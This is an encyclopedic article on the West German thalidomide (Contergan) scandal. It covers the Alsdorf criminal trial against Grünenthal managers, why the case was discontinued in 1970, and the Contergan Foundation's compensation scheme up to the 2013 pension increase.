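# The Contergan criminal trial at Alsdorf and the Contergan Foundation

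## How did a sleeping pill lead to criminal charges against company managers?

Contergan was a West German sedative and sleeping pill whose active ingredient was thalidomide. Chemie Grünenthal, a pharmaceutical company based in Stolberg near Aachen, sold it from 1 October 1957 to 27 November 1961. Adults who took it for long periods developed nerve damage, and thousands of women who took it in early pregnancy gave birth to children with severe malformations of the limbs and internal organs. In May 1968, managers and scientists of the company went on trial in the nearby town of Alsdorf for bodily harm and negligent killing. The court discontinued the case in December 1970 without a verdict. The children received payments from a public foundation, now called the Contergan Foundation. The 1971 statute that created it also ended their claims against the company.

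### Launch and marketing

The Wirtz family, which already owned a soap and detergent business, founded Grünenthal in January 1946, and the firm grew on penicillin. In the spring of 1954, two newly hired researchers, the pharmacologist Herbert Keller and the pharmacist Wilhelm Kunz, synthesised thalidomide there (Frank, Groß and Biermanns, *Before thalidomide*, 2026). The company tested it on animals, mainly rodents, and found no dose that killed half of them, the usual measure of how poisonous a substance is. That made thalidomide look far safer than barbiturates, the common sleeping pills of the time, which could kill in overdose. But these tests measured only acute poisoning and could not reveal nerve damage that builds up over months of use, or harm to an embryo.

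Trials on patients began in 1955. That December, nine doctors reported their results at a meeting in the factory, where four favoured the drug, four had mixed impressions and one opposed it, according to The Sydney Morning Herald (1968). Another doctor, who ran a sanatorium, stopped his trial because his patients could not tolerate the drug. Heinrich Mückter, Grünenthal's head of research, suggested in a letter that too much of the drug over too long a time had disturbed the nervous system. If the newspaper quoted the letter accurately, Mückter had considered nerve effects before the launch. However, the newspaper was describing the case the prosecution planned to present, and no verdict ever settled what the company knew and when.

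Contergan went on sale without a prescription, at 3.90 DM for thirty tablets. Grünenthal placed fifty advertisements in medical journals and sent 200,000 letters to doctors. An internal circular of September 1957 set the theme of the campaign, that the drug was sure to work and completely non-poisonous. This seemed to be confirmed in 1960, when the medical press reported that a person had swallowed 144 tablets of the stronger version, Contergan forte, in a suicide attempt and survived without lasting harm. By that spring Contergan was the most popular sleeping pill in West Germany and the second best-selling medicine after Aspirin, according to *Contergan* (Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm, 2017), a volume by several historians. The company put the number of daily users at 350,000 at the end of 1959 and at about a million in the autumn of 1961. Around five million people took the drug at some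 point, and it brought in 24 million DM over four years.

Grünenthal began promoting Contergan for pregnant women in 1958. In May of that year, a Munich gynaecologist named Blasiu published a favourable article on the drug's use in 370 patients, 160 of them nursing mothers. None were pregnant, and Blasiu later said that he never gave sleeping pills to expectant mothers. Grünenthal nevertheless sent extracts to 40,245 general practitioners, with a letter about the strains of pregnancy and the need for a sedative that would hurt "neither mother nor child". According to The Sydney Morning Herald, Blasiu told the German authorities in 1964 that he had known nothing of the letter and would have resisted it.

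### What the law required of a drug maker

West Germany had no general medicines statute in 1957. Under the principle of self-monitoring, each manufacturer decided how to test a new substance, and no rule required tests for harm to the unborn child, according to *Gerichtsverfahren im Contergan-Fall* (2017) by the research service of the German parliament, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. Lawmakers had seen the need for a statute since the beginning of the century, but resistance from the affected trades defeated several attempts. In the 1950s, when a statute seemed near, the authorities left legally doubtful approval rules in place as a stopgap, so companies could launch products without effective control.

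The Bundestag, the West German parliament, passed the first Medicines Act in May 1961, half a year before anyone publicly linked Contergan to malformations. Kirk (1999) cites this timing in *Der Contergan-Fall*, a study based on the trial files and government records, to refute the many later accounts that treat the Act as a response to the drug. The Act defined what a medicine was and regulated manufacture, labelling and registration, but it did not make registration depend on proof that a drug was safe and effective. The Medicines Act of 1976 was the first to introduce such a requirement.

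An application to sell thalidomide in the United States reached the Food and Drug Administration, the federal drug regulator, in September 1960, but the agency never approved it. Kirk attributes this to stricter law and a central authority, but also to the care of one official, Frances Kelsey, who was handling a larger assignment of her own for the first time. Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm likewise warn against giving regulation too much credit, since chance also played a part. West Germany had no comparable approval procedure through which an official with Kelsey's doubts could have acted on them.

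### Nerve damage and the late warnings

Grünenthal received the first independent complaint in July 1958 from Gustav Schmaltz, a professor in Frankfurt, who had observed giddiness and slight disturbances of balance in elderly patients. The company replied that nobody had reported such effects before, although according to the prosecution, three doctors in its own early trials had. In 1959 doctors began to notice a more serious condition, polyneuritis, in adults who had taken the drug for a long time. Polyneuritis is damage to many nerves at once, and it is painful and sometimes disabling. Reports of side effects were isolated in 1958 and 1959 but arrived steadily in 1960 and 1961.

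Few people outside the company knew how many reports it had received. Doctors and pharmacists who suspected a side effect usually wrote only to the manufacturer, and professional convention discouraged them from publishing before they had scientific proof, let alone going to the newspapers. The historian Anne Crumbach argues, in the volume edited by Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm, that Grünenthal therefore held most of the knowledge about its own product and could delay the spread of that knowledge. The first articles on nerve damage appeared in medical journals in May 1961. The news magazine *Der Spiegel* took up the subject in August but set off no public debate.

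Grünenthal did not add notes on these side effects to the instructions for use until 1961, and the Aachen court later judged these warnings late and inadequate. In May of that year, the company also applied to make the drug prescription-only, a decision that each state made for itself. North Rhine-Westphalia, where Grünenthal was based, introduced the requirement, while some other states still saw no need for it.

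A prescription rule could reduce the risk of polyneuritis by limiting long-term use, but it was a poor safeguard for pregnant women. Their own doctors might well have received the 1958 letter, and even brief use could cause malformations. Thalidomide harmed the embryo when the mother took it between about 35 and 50 days after her last menstruation, when many women do not yet know that they are pregnant. Margit Hudelmaier, who was born without arms and later chaired the federal association of Contergan victims, has said that her mother took a single tablet.

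### The malformations and the withdrawal

In 1960 two German physicians, Kosenow and Pfeiffer, described a new type of malformation, and in 1961 many clinics saw it increasingly often. Typically the long bones of the arms or legs were missing or stunted, so that the hands or feet grew close to the trunk. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician at the Hamburg university children's clinic, began to look for the cause. Lenz and Knapp reported in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie* (1962) that 0.17 per cent of newborns in Hamburg, roughly one in 600, had the condition, while other malformations had not become more frequent. Because only this rare type had increased, the rise suggested a new and specific cause, and Lenz questioned the mothers about their pregnancies. He considered and rejected X-rays, radioactive fallout and attempted abortions, among other explanations. According to Time's *Thalidomide on Trial*,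 he later showed the court a graph in which the malformations followed thalidomide sales by about eight months. This delay would be expected if the damage occurs in the first weeks of pregnancy.

Lenz voiced his suspicion at a meeting of paediatricians in Düsseldorf on 19 November 1961. Grünenthal wrote to doctors on 25 November. The next day the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* published the first press report, and on 27 November the company took Contergan off the market. The authorities had not banned the drug. The Medicines Act had been in force for only a few months, and officials with no experience applying it hesitated.

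### Two groups of victims

The criminal case concerned two kinds of injury that raised different questions of proof. The adults with polyneuritis had taken the drug themselves, and the company had received warnings about their condition over about three years. The children were injured before birth, and public suspicion about their injuries arose only days before the drug was withdrawn. No reliable count of the injured adults exists. The Sydney Morning Herald reported at least 1,000 people with severe nerve damage in West Germany, while Time reported about 5,000 with permanent injury.

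Estimates of the number of affected children range from about 2,400 to 5,000, largely because some count births and others count survivors. Kirk gives about 5,000 births and says some 40 per cent of these children died soon afterwards. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* (Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn, 2021) also puts the number of injured West German children at some 5,000. On Kirk's figures, about 3,000 children would have survived infancy, which fits Lenz's count of 3,049 living victims in 1988. The victims' association estimates that about 2,400 are still living, which fits the official register. In March 2016 the Contergan Foundation had 2,646 people in Germany registered, of whom 284 had died, leaving 2,362 alive. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages give a figure of about 2,500 affected children, which lies between the registered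 and surviving totals.

Lenz's count and the register still differ by several hundred. Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm point out that doctors had no duty to report the malformations, and that damage to internal organs is invisible and has not always been recognized as an effect of the drug. Some of the injuries may also have come from other products containing thalidomide, such as Grippex, a cold remedy Grünenthal had sold since late 1956, but nobody knows how many. Worldwide totals are even less precise. One of these works gives up to 10,000 children, and another gives at least 10,000.

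### From the investigation to the indictment

The Aachen public prosecutor's office opened its investigation at the end of 1961. It could not charge Grünenthal itself, because German criminal law requires personal guilt for punishment and so allows only people, not companies, to be convicted. The prosecutors therefore had to show separately for each manager what he had known, what he could have done and what he had failed to do. This was difficult in a firm where reports of side effects passed through research, sales and management, and it helps to explain why the investigation took more than five years.

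Investigators seized company documents and questioned former employees. They also gathered evidence abroad. Kelsey gave a statement to officials from Aachen. William McBride, an Australian gynaecologist who had also discovered that thalidomide caused malformations, gave one to staff of the West German embassy in Sydney. Kirk found these statements in the trial records. Most of them had not been used because the case ended before the court reached the question of fault for the malformations.

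On 14 March 1967 the prosecutors charged nine men with intentional and negligent bodily harm, negligent killing and breaches of drug law. The drug law charges carried up to ten years' hard labour in especially serious cases, according to *Thalidomide Trial* in the New Zealand newspaper The Press (1967). The indictment was 952 pages long according to that report and 972 according to Time. It named 378 witnesses, including 26 experts, according to *Makers Of Thalidomide To Face Trial In May* in The Press (1968). Other sources give 352 witnesses, evidently because they leave out the experts.

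The accused were the owner, six current employees and two former ones. Hermann Wirtz, a member of the founding family, headed the firm and was 70 when he was indicted. Jacob Chauvistré and Hermann Leufgens were joint managing directors, and Klaus Winandi ran sales. Chauvistré, Winandi and Mückter had decided to launch Contergan at a meeting on 2 September 1957.

Mückter, a physician and chemist, had led research at Grünenthal since 1946. During the war he had worked on typhus vaccines for the German army in occupied Krakow. Frank and colleagues show from Polish investigation files that he carried out unethical experiments on people there. The 1967 charges did not concern that period, but his pay mattered to the case because it gave him a personal interest in sales. He received at least one per cent of the profits from product sales, more than 1.9 million DM between 1951 and 1961, according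 to Frank and colleagues. The Sydney Morning Herald described the bonus as one per cent of turnover. One per cent of Contergan's 24 million DM in sales would be 240,000 DM, so unless his share was much larger, most of the money came from the firm's other products.

The court admitted the indictment against all nine. Seven of them attended the opening of the trial on 27 May 1968, and the other two were too ill to come. All denied the charges. They maintained that they had acted promptly and responsibly once they learned of the danger of nerve damage, and argued that nobody had yet proved that thalidomide caused the malformations.

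## Why did the Alsdorf trial end without a verdict?

The Aachen Regional Court ended the Alsdorf trial on 18 December 1970 because it judged each defendant's fault to be minor and saw no public interest in prosecuting them further. The judges accepted that thalidomide had caused both the nerve damage and the malformations, and they held that Grünenthal had warned doctors and patients of the nerve damage too late. During the trial, the prosecution had to prove causation while experts disagreed, establish that injury to an unborn child counted as bodily harm under the law, and show what each manager had personally done wrong.

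### The course of the trial

The court sat in a converted canteen in Alsdorf, The Sydney Morning Herald reported during the trial. German procedure does not allow a trial hearing against an absent defendant, so the court proceeded against only the seven men who appeared on 27 May 1968, without the two who were ill. Illness could also force the trial to start again, because the law at that time required a restart after any break of more than ten days. Injured adults and the families of injured children joined the prosecutors as joint plaintiffs (Nebenkläger), a role German law gives victims in some criminal cases.

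The Press had expected the trial to take about twelve months, and Time had expected at least two years. The trial lasted almost 31 months, with 283 hearing days. The prosecution had collected 70,000 pages of evidence. Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm call the case the most extensive criminal trial in modern German legal history up to that point.

In the part of the case that concerned adult users, the prosecutors accused the men of selling a drug that did unacceptable harm even when people took it as instructed, according to The Sydney Morning Herald. They said the men had not tested it properly and had advertised it as safe when they could not guarantee that it was. They alleged that users had itched, shaken, sweated and vomited, that some had lost the ability to stand upright, and that the accused had dismissed reports of these reactions when they reached the company.

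Time described a trial in two phases, in which the prosecution would first try to show that thalidomide had caused the damage, and then that the executives were knowingly responsible and negligent. The trial therefore began with the scientific dispute, which soon became what Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm call a battle of experts. Lenz, the Hamburg paediatrician who had traced the malformations to the drug, was the best-known scientist on the prosecution's side, and the defence challenged him as biased. Ernst Chain, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on penicillin, gave evidence for the defence.

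### Could judges decide what scientists disputed?

Lenz's evidence that thalidomide caused the malformations was largely statistical. The British pharmacologist George Somers had also produced similar malformations in rabbits in 1962. But nobody could yet explain how the drug acted on the embryo, and some of the experts at Alsdorf rejected the link between the drug and the malformations.

The court distinguished legal proof from scientific proof. A scientist may want certainty that excludes every other possibility, but judges in a German criminal court weigh all the evidence freely and may be convinced once no reasonable doubt remains. By this standard, the judges held that thalidomide had caused both kinds of injury, although the experts disagreed among themselves.

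Armin Kaufmann, a professor of criminal law at Bonn, attacked this reasoning in the legal journal *Juristenzeitung* in 1971. He distinguished the facts of a case from general laws of nature. A judge can determine from testimony and records whether a particular mother took Contergan and whether she took it in the sensitive weeks. Whether thalidomide can cause such malformations at all is a question about nature, and its answer is the same everywhere. Kaufmann held that the judge's free conviction covers only the facts of the case. General laws of nature have to come from science, and where the scientists in the field have not accepted one, a judge may not rely on personal belief instead. Otherwise one court could convict on a supposed law of nature that the court in the next town rejected.

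This is a serious objection, since judges have no special competence in embryology, but its force depends on how much agreement counts as acceptance. If every expert has to agree, a company can block a conviction by finding one respectable scientist who dissents, and a large company will usually find one. Kaufmann's rule is also a weaker criticism of the Aachen court than its wording suggests, because by 1970 most scientists outside the courtroom accepted that thalidomide caused the malformations. The Federal Court of Justice took a position close to that of the Aachen judges in its leather spray judgment of 1990. Kaufmann concluded that the legislature should create offences that punish the dangerous act, so that a conviction would no longer depend on proving what had caused each injury.

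### Was a malformed child an injured person in law?

German criminal law punished bodily harm to a person, but Contergan had acted on embryos. The criminal code treated a child as a person only from the start of birth. Before that, the abortion provisions protected it only against intentional killing. No provision expressly covered negligent injury to an unborn child. The defence could therefore argue that, even if Contergan had caused the malformations, there had been no person to injure when the drug took effect.

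The court rejected this argument. The judges reasoned that a child born without arms lives as a person with a damaged body, so the damage counted as bodily harm even though its cause lay before birth. The same reasoning allowed a charge of negligent killing if the child died of its malformations after birth.

Kaufmann and other criminal lawyers disagreed, arguing that the victim had to be a person already when the harmful act took effect. They also objected that, under the court's approach, a manager whose negligence killed an embryo would go unpunished, because the law did not punish negligent abortion, while a manager whose negligence left the embryo alive but malformed would be guilty of a crime. The court's reading did avoid a result that many people would find harder to accept, in which thousands of living people with lifelong injuries did not count as injured. But a criminal court may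 not extend a statute to close a gap, however unjust the gap seems, and on this point the critics had the better legal argument. The Federal Court of Justice adopted their test in 1983, in a case about a doctor's treatment of a pregnant woman.

A conviction for harm to the adults with polyneuritis did not depend on the legal status of the embryo, because those adults were already persons when they were harmed.

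### What did each man have to answer for?

To convict a manager of negligence, the court had to find that he had broken a duty of care, that he could have foreseen the injury, and that the injury would not have happened if he had acted properly. These findings could differ for each defendant and date. For example, a warning that reached the research department in 1959 did not prove that the head of sales knew of it that year. A warning that became due only in 1960 could not have prevented nerve damage that a patient already had in early 1959. To convict a manager of intentional bodily harm, the court also had to find that he had at least accepted the injuries as a possible result and continued selling the drug.

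Evidence that looks overwhelming against a company can be much weaker against one of its managers. In The Conversation's *Nazis, lies and spying private detectives*, Michael Magazanik, an Australian lawyer who acted for thalidomide victims, describes "a clear picture of outrageous culpability". But when the interviewer asked how senior executives could keep pursuing profit so zealously despite the warnings, Magazanik called the matter "imponderable". The Alsdorf prosecutors had to answer that question for each defendant to prove the charge of intentional harm, whereas a civil claim for negligence can succeed without an answer.

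### The order of 18 December 1970

The court explained its reasoning in a long order, which the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages quote extensively. After accepting causation, the judges considered the prosecution's claim that Grünenthal had tested Contergan poorly before the launch. They did not blame the accused for the testing as far as polyneuritis was concerned, because even if the company had tested too little, a proper and conscientious pharmacological examination would not necessarily have revealed the nerve damage.

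The court was much stricter about the years after the launch. It applied the general principle of German law that anyone who creates a source of danger must prevent harm from it. Almost all the experts had agreed that every medicine has some harmful side effects. A company that sells a medicine therefore creates a danger along with the benefit, and must monitor that danger for as long as it sells the product.

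The judges used the term *Schwebezustand*, a period of suspicion, for the time when doctors have reported a side effect but nobody yet knows whether the drug is to blame. Continuing sales unchanged during this period could harm patients, while a warning or withdrawal could lose the company money over a false suspicion. The court held that the patient's interest in staying unharmed comes before the manufacturer's interest in unrestricted sales, and added that patients who know nothing of the suspicion cannot protect themselves. The manufacturer must therefore bear the risk, and as a rule it has to act even on "a slight degree of suspicion", without waiting for scientific proof.

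The court's central finding on fault was that Grünenthal had failed in this duty with regard to nerve damage. Doctors and consumers had not learned in time that Contergan was suspected of causing polyneuritis after prolonged use, and the information they eventually received was inadequate in form and content.

The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages interpret the order more broadly, as blaming the manufacturer for the Contergan injuries in general and clearing doctors and mothers of any share in the harm to the children. The passages they quote do not support this, because they concern only a suspicion about long-term use and nerve damage. The court stopped the trial before it had heard the case on fault for the malformations, so it did not decide whether the accused could have foreseen them. The order therefore supports neither the claim that the managers should have foreseen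 the malformations nor the claim that nobody could have.

To convict the managers of harming the children, the court would have needed to find that they could have foreseen harm to an unborn child, or at least had reason to investigate it. The finding that warnings about polyneuritis came late did not establish this. A prompt, clear warning would probably have reduced sales, and some pregnant women would then never have taken the drug. But a doctor who knew only that months of use could damage the nerves had no obvious reason to refuse a patient a few tablets.

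The judges also criticised the federal and state health authorities, which in their view had not put enough pressure on the accused. They took into account the lack of a legal basis, staff shortages and incomplete knowledge of the problem, but still found indecision and "all too great hesitation". According to the World Socialist Web Site (2012), however, Grünenthal's management agreed to withdraw Contergan only after health officials threatened to ban it.

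The court was equally critical of the drug commission of the German medical profession, whose timid reaction the judges found partly incomprehensible. The commission had no official powers, and Grünenthal may not have told it everything. But it could have informed doctors itself, quickly and in detail, once it saw that the company was not doing so. The court did not say that any of these bodies shared the guilt.

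### Discontinuance for minor guilt

Section 153 of the Code of Criminal Procedure allowed a court to end a case without a verdict if the guilt was minor and no public interest required prosecution. It applied only to the less serious class of offences. Some of the charges carried up to ten years' hard labour, but they still belonged to this class because German law classified an offence by its ordinary penalty and ignored any increase for especially serious cases. The prosecution had to consent, and it did. The joint plaintiffs had no veto, and nobody could appeal against the order ending the case.

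"Minor" referred to each man's personal blame, not to the injuries. Several of the court's findings supported a low degree of blame: the accused were not at fault for failing to discover the nerve damage before the launch, the authorities had also hesitated, and no German court had previously spelled out such a strict duty for the period of suspicion. Still, the conclusion is hard to reconcile with the duty itself. If even a slight suspicion obliges a manufacturer to act, a company that received steadily more reports in 1960 and did not add a warning until 1961 fell well short of its duty. A court could have judged the same facts differently, particularly for the managers who saw most of the reports.

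In weighing the public interest, the court could consider that Grünenthal had promised the children 100 million DM in the settlement agreement of 10 April 1970. The accused had also admitted misconduct in guarded terms and made payments from their own money. Until section 153a took effect in 1975, a court could not end a case on condition that the accused paid money, so in 1970 the payments could count only as a reason why punishment was less necessary.

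The trial continued for another eight months after the April 1970 settlement, although some accounts date its end to that month. The settlement could influence the court's view of the public interest, but a private contract could not end the prosecution, and the judges and prosecutors still had to agree to stop. The photo agency picture alliance gives the right date but writes that the court discontinued the case "following a settlement", which can suggest that the agreement itself ended the prosecution.

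The court ended the trial on the grounds of minor guilt and a lack of public interest, as Valle Thiele (2012) correctly states in *Wenn der Staat stiften geht*. Another common error is to say that the court found guilt impossible to establish. Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm come close to this when they write that the case proved not to be justiciable, meaning that a court could not resolve it. That may be a fair judgement on a trial that had lost focus after 283 days, but it was not the ground for the order. The court did not convict anyone, so the accused left Alsdorf without a criminal record from the case and were still presumed innocent.

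### Did politicians stop the trial?

Josef Neuberger, a Social Democrat who had previously been the lawyer of Grünenthal's owner, Hermann Wirtz, became justice minister of North Rhine-Westphalia in December 1966. According to Valle Thiele, Neuberger's law firm took part in the company's defence while he was the minister responsible for the prosecution. Hans Dahs senior represented Wirtz in the trial, according to a victims' group statement published by Lawyer Monthly.

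In November 2014, Harold Evans, who had led the British campaign for thalidomide children as editor of *The Sunday Times*, argued in *The Guardian* that political interference had helped the men responsible escape justice. Neuberger's double role was an important part of his argument.

A justice minister had no authority over the judges, but he could instruct his state's public prosecutors. Because the court needed their consent to discontinue the case, Neuberger had a lawful way to influence the outcome. This makes the conflict of interest more serious than a past acquaintance alone would be. It does not show that he used his power, and the early course of the case suggests that he did not simply shield his former client from prosecution. The Aachen prosecutors indicted the client in March 1967, three months after Neuberger took office, and then pursued the case in court for two and a half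 years. Any decisive intervention would have had to come later, when the prosecutors considered whether to consent.

The government of North Rhine-Westphalia commissioned historians to examine the question. The Belgian broadcaster BRF reported that speculation about ties between politics, the justice system and Grünenthal had persisted, and that the state wanted to know whether everything had been done properly. The researchers worked through official files and letters between authorities, and found more material than expected. Thomas Großbölting led the project from 2013 to 2015, according to the University of Münster's *Historische Aufarbeitung der Haltung des Landes Nordrhein-Westfalen zu Contergan und seinen Folgen*. Niklas Lenhard-Schramm wrote the study, which has more than 300 pages on the legal consequences of the scandal.

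Lenhard-Schramm explains the ending differently from Evans. In the summary that he and Großbölting published in 2017, the trial turned into a battle of experts, lost itself in a "procedural no man's land" and proved unsuitable for a court to resolve. They do not mention political intervention as a cause. The state paid for this research into its own conduct, which is a reason for caution, but the Gesundheitsministerium Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Einladung zur Pressekonferenz* (2016) describes the study as independent and names professors from Bielefeld and Cologne on its advisory board. Evans was not neutral either, having campaigned for the victims for decades.

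The difficulties of the trial are enough to explain why judges and prosecutors wanted to end it. After 283 days they had not begun to examine fault for the malformations, a conviction would have faced an appeal on causation and on the status of the embryo, and the children's families had already accepted a settlement. Neuberger should have had no part in a case against a former client, and his position gave the victims good reason to distrust the result. But proving that he brought about that result would require evidence that he or his ministry had pressed the prosecutors to consent.

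## What did the victims receive in place of their claims?

The children injured by Contergan received a lump sum and a lifelong monthly pension from a public foundation, and they lost any claim they might have had against Grünenthal. The company had promised them 100 million DM in the settlement agreement of April 1970, but the 1971 Foundation Act replaced that agreement before anyone carried it out. The pensions stayed low for decades. Taxpayers have paid them in full since 1997, and the highest pension rose sixfold in 2013.

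### The settlement agreement

Grünenthal reached the agreement on 10 April 1970 with the lawyer who represented injured children as joint plaintiffs at Alsdorf. The Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) later summarised the terms in its *Order of 21 November 2023*. Grünenthal promised 100 million DM on condition that the children and their parents waived "any claims" against it for the malformations. The company did not admit any legal duty to pay.

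Under Section 7 of the agreement, two committees were to examine the cases, and a committee of trustees was to divide the money according to their findings. The trustees were to use the standards by which German courts set compensation for pain and suffering. The total was fixed, so a larger payment to one child left less for the others.

Section 11 allowed Grünenthal to suspend payments or reclaim money unless it was also safe from claims by social insurers and welfare offices. When one of these bodies paid for an injured child's treatment, the child's claim for that cost could pass to that body under German law, and the parents could then no longer waive it. Without section 11, Grünenthal might have paid the full 100 million DM and still faced lawsuits over the same injuries.

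### Why the families accepted, and why the agreement failed

The families' representatives put the total damage at 1.5 billion DM but accepted a fifteenth of that. The *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Errichtung einer nationalen Stiftung* (1970), the federal government's bill for a foundation, gives their reasons. The families might lose in court, the proceedings could last many more years, and the representatives expected all the lawsuits together to cost about 50 million DM. To win, the families would have had to prove both that thalidomide caused the malformations and that the company's leading people could have foreseen them. The trial at Alsdorf had run for almost two years without settling either question.

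By the representatives' figures, suing was worth more than settling if the chance of winning the full amount was better than about one in ten. But families that needed money for treatment and schooling could not easily wait for a judgment, and the company, which had earned 24 million DM from Contergan sales, might have been unable to pay a judgment of 1.5 billion DM.

Most of the families signed the waiver, but insurers and welfare offices still had claims. The federal government feared that these bodies would take a large part of the 100 million DM and also stop their own payments to the children. Grünenthal would not pay while the insurers and welfare offices could still sue it. A contract between the company and the families could not bind insurers who had not signed it, but a statute could.

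### The 1971 Foundation Act

Parliament passed the Act on 17 December 1971, and it took effect on 31 October 1972, when most of the children were about ten to fourteen years old. It created a public-law foundation called "Hilfswerk für behinderte Kinder" (relief organisation for disabled children), now the Contergan Foundation. Grünenthal contributed its 100 million DM plus interest, which the foundation could spend only on Contergan victims. The federal government contributed another 100 million DM, half for Contergan victims and half for disabled people generally. The victims' share therefore came to 150 million DM.

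Each recognised victim received a lump sum of 1,000 to 25,000 DM, and all but those with minor injuries also received a monthly pension of 100 to 450 DM. Both amounts depended on the severity of the injury. The 1970 bill had proposed a lump sum of up to 40,000 DM and a monthly pension of 50 to 400 DM, so parliament moved money from the lump sum to the pension. For the most severely injured, the extra 50 DM a month would have taken 25 years to make up for the 15,000 DM cut from the lump sum.

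Victims could apply whether or not they had joined the settlement, and they did not have to prove that anyone at Grünenthal was at fault. According to the bill's explanatory notes, they also did not need exact proof that the mother had taken the drug, as long as the type of malformation and the other circumstances did not rule it out. The bill set no limits on the date of birth, because some women might have taken leftover tablets after the drug's withdrawal. It provided for a commission of four doctors and a lawyer to decide who qualified.

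Section 23 of the Act extinguished all of these victims' claims against Grünenthal, its shareholders, managing directors and employees. It also extinguished claims that had passed to insurers or welfare offices, which gave the company the protection it had sought in section 11 of the settlement agreement. Claims under the settlement agreement became invalid.

Victims living abroad had to waive their claims irrevocably in writing before they received anything, because the legislature was not sure that a German statute could extinguish claims outside Germany. The Act also excluded people whose mothers had taken thalidomide that a licensee or another company had made and sold on its own responsibility.

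Adults with polyneuritis received nothing from the foundation, because the Act covered only malformations caused before birth. Section 23 did not affect their claims against Grünenthal.

### How far 150 million DM went

The 150 million DM came to about 60,000 DM for each of the roughly 2,500 survivors. That would have covered the highest pension, 5,400 DM a year, for about eleven years, or for six and a half years if the foundation first paid the highest lump sum of 25,000 DM. Interest would have made the money last longer, but the full 60,000 DM would have had to earn 9 per cent every year to pay that pension indefinitely.

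In 2012, 1,624 of the 2,681 recipients received the highest pension. The original fund therefore could not support lifelong pensions for people who were still children in 1972, even without increases for inflation.

Parliament soon had to add money to the foundation. In 1976 the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes über die Errichtung einer Stiftung*, a bill to amend the Act, proposed raising pensions by 30 per cent because they had not changed since 1972, while the cost of living had risen considerably. The federal government added 50 million DM that year and another 170 million DM in 1980, bringing its total to 320 million DM, more than three times Grünenthal's contribution.

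### The Constitutional Court's judgment of 1976

On 8 July 1976 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on three cases about the Act. Two concerned the provision on when the Act took effect, which the court upheld. The court rejected the third, a complaint against the replacement of the settlement claims.

The judges held that the claims under the settlement agreement were property protected by Article 14 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. They gave particular weight to claims that compensate for lost quality of life, since the injured person's existence may depend on them. The legislature could reshape such claims but had to preserve their core.

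The court then found that what the victims received was worth no less than the claims they lost. The settlement had been limited to 100 million DM, which would not have covered all the individual claims, while the Act made 150 million DM available. The Act also provided an orderly procedure, included victims who had not joined the settlement, and generally left victims' other social benefits untouched.

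Finally, the judges held that the legislature had to keep checking whether the foundation's benefits met the responsibility it had taken on, and to raise pensions or act in some other way if they did not. This duty was important because the state had closed off the victims' only other source of payment.

The comparison with the settlement was fair to the families who had signed it, because they had already agreed to give up their lawsuits. It was less convincing for those who had refused, since section 23 took away a claim for damages that they had chosen to keep. The court responded by treating the victims as a group with a common fate and assessing the solution as a whole. This approach is reasonable if most lawsuits would have failed or bankrupted the company, but it would not satisfy a victim with an unusually strong case.

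### Small increases and a second payment from Grünenthal

Parliament raised the pensions several times after 1976, and since 1997 the federal budget has paid for them entirely. In 2005 the foundation became the "Conterganstiftung für behinderte Menschen" (Contergan foundation for disabled people). The federal government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über die Conterganstiftung für behinderte Menschen* (2005) explained that the victims had long been adults.

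By 2008 many victims had new health problems, caused by years of unnatural strain on their bodies. That year the government proposed raising their pensions by 5 per cent. Parliament doubled them instead, to between 242 and 1,090 euros a month.

Grünenthal also agreed to pay the foundation another 50 million euros. Michael Wirtz, who headed the company, announced the payment after talks with the victims' federation, as BRF reported in *Aachen*. The company had no legal obligation to pay, since section 23 had ended its liability. The foundation added 50 million euros from its own assets and used the money for yearly special payments of 460 to 3,680 euros per person. It had planned to continue these payments until 2033, but low interest rates were eroding the fund, so it paid out the rest in 2022.

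Grünenthal's two contributions, 100 million DM and 50 million euros, add up to about 101 million euros before interest.

### The complaints of 2010

Several victims born between 1959 and 1962 asked the Constitutional Court to order higher benefits. They wanted at least what people injured by a medicine could claim under later law, and estimated their individual losses at between half a million and more than two million euros. They also argued that the state shared responsibility because it had not controlled medicines properly when Contergan was on sale.

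In its *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2010), the Bundesverfassungsgericht refused to hear the complaints, mainly on procedural grounds. The complainants had missed the deadline for challenging the older statutes, had not gone to the lower courts first, and had not argued their case in enough detail. The judges added that they could intervene only if the legislature had obviously failed in its duty, and after the increases of 2008 and 2009 they saw no such failure.

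They also questioned the comparison with later drug law, which makes manufacturers liable even without fault. That law allowed up to 600,000 euros for one person, but when a single drug injured many people, it capped the total at 120 million euros or 7.2 million euros a year in pensions. The foundation had paid benefits to 2,872 people since 1972. Split among them, 7.2 million euros a year would have given each about 209 euros a month, less than the lowest Contergan pension at the time. The foundation had also paid out 437.84 million euros between 1972 and 2007, well above the cap on lump sums.

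This reply shows that the later law would not have made every victim rich, but it barely addresses what they needed. The Bundesverfassungsgericht described the pension as help with living, not as compensation for the malformations. If that is its purpose, the right amount depends on what life with the injuries costs, and parliament had already commissioned research on this question.

### The Heidelberg study and the increase of 2013

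The Institute of Gerontology at Heidelberg University surveyed the victims between September 2010 and December 2012. *Der Conterganskandal* (2012), the federal government's reply to questions from the Left Party, reported the first results. The researchers found that secondary damage was increasing and that the victims were losing their independence, so they needed more personal assistance, technical aids and home alterations. About 61 per cent had jobs. A quarter still received support from their ageing parents, and 36 per cent of the women and 22 per cent of the men relied on their children for some kinds of help.

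In the same reply, the government put the average amount a victim had received since 1972 at 219,277 euros. Over forty years, that is about 460 euros a month.

Parliament responded in 2013 with the largest pension increase in the foundation's history, which applied from January of that year. The table shows the monthly pension at several dates. The figures come from the Federal Constitutional Court, the federal government's 2012 reply and its 2024 report to parliament on the foundation, *Bericht über die Auswirkungen des Fünften und Sechsten Änderungsgesetzes des Conterganstiftungsgesetzes*.

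| Date | Lowest pension | Highest pension |
|---|---|---|
| October 1972 | 100 DM (about 51 euros) | 450 DM (about 230 euros) |
| July 2008 | 242 euros | 1,090 euros |
| July 2012 | 255 euros | 1,152 euros |
| January 2013 | 612 euros | 6,912 euros |
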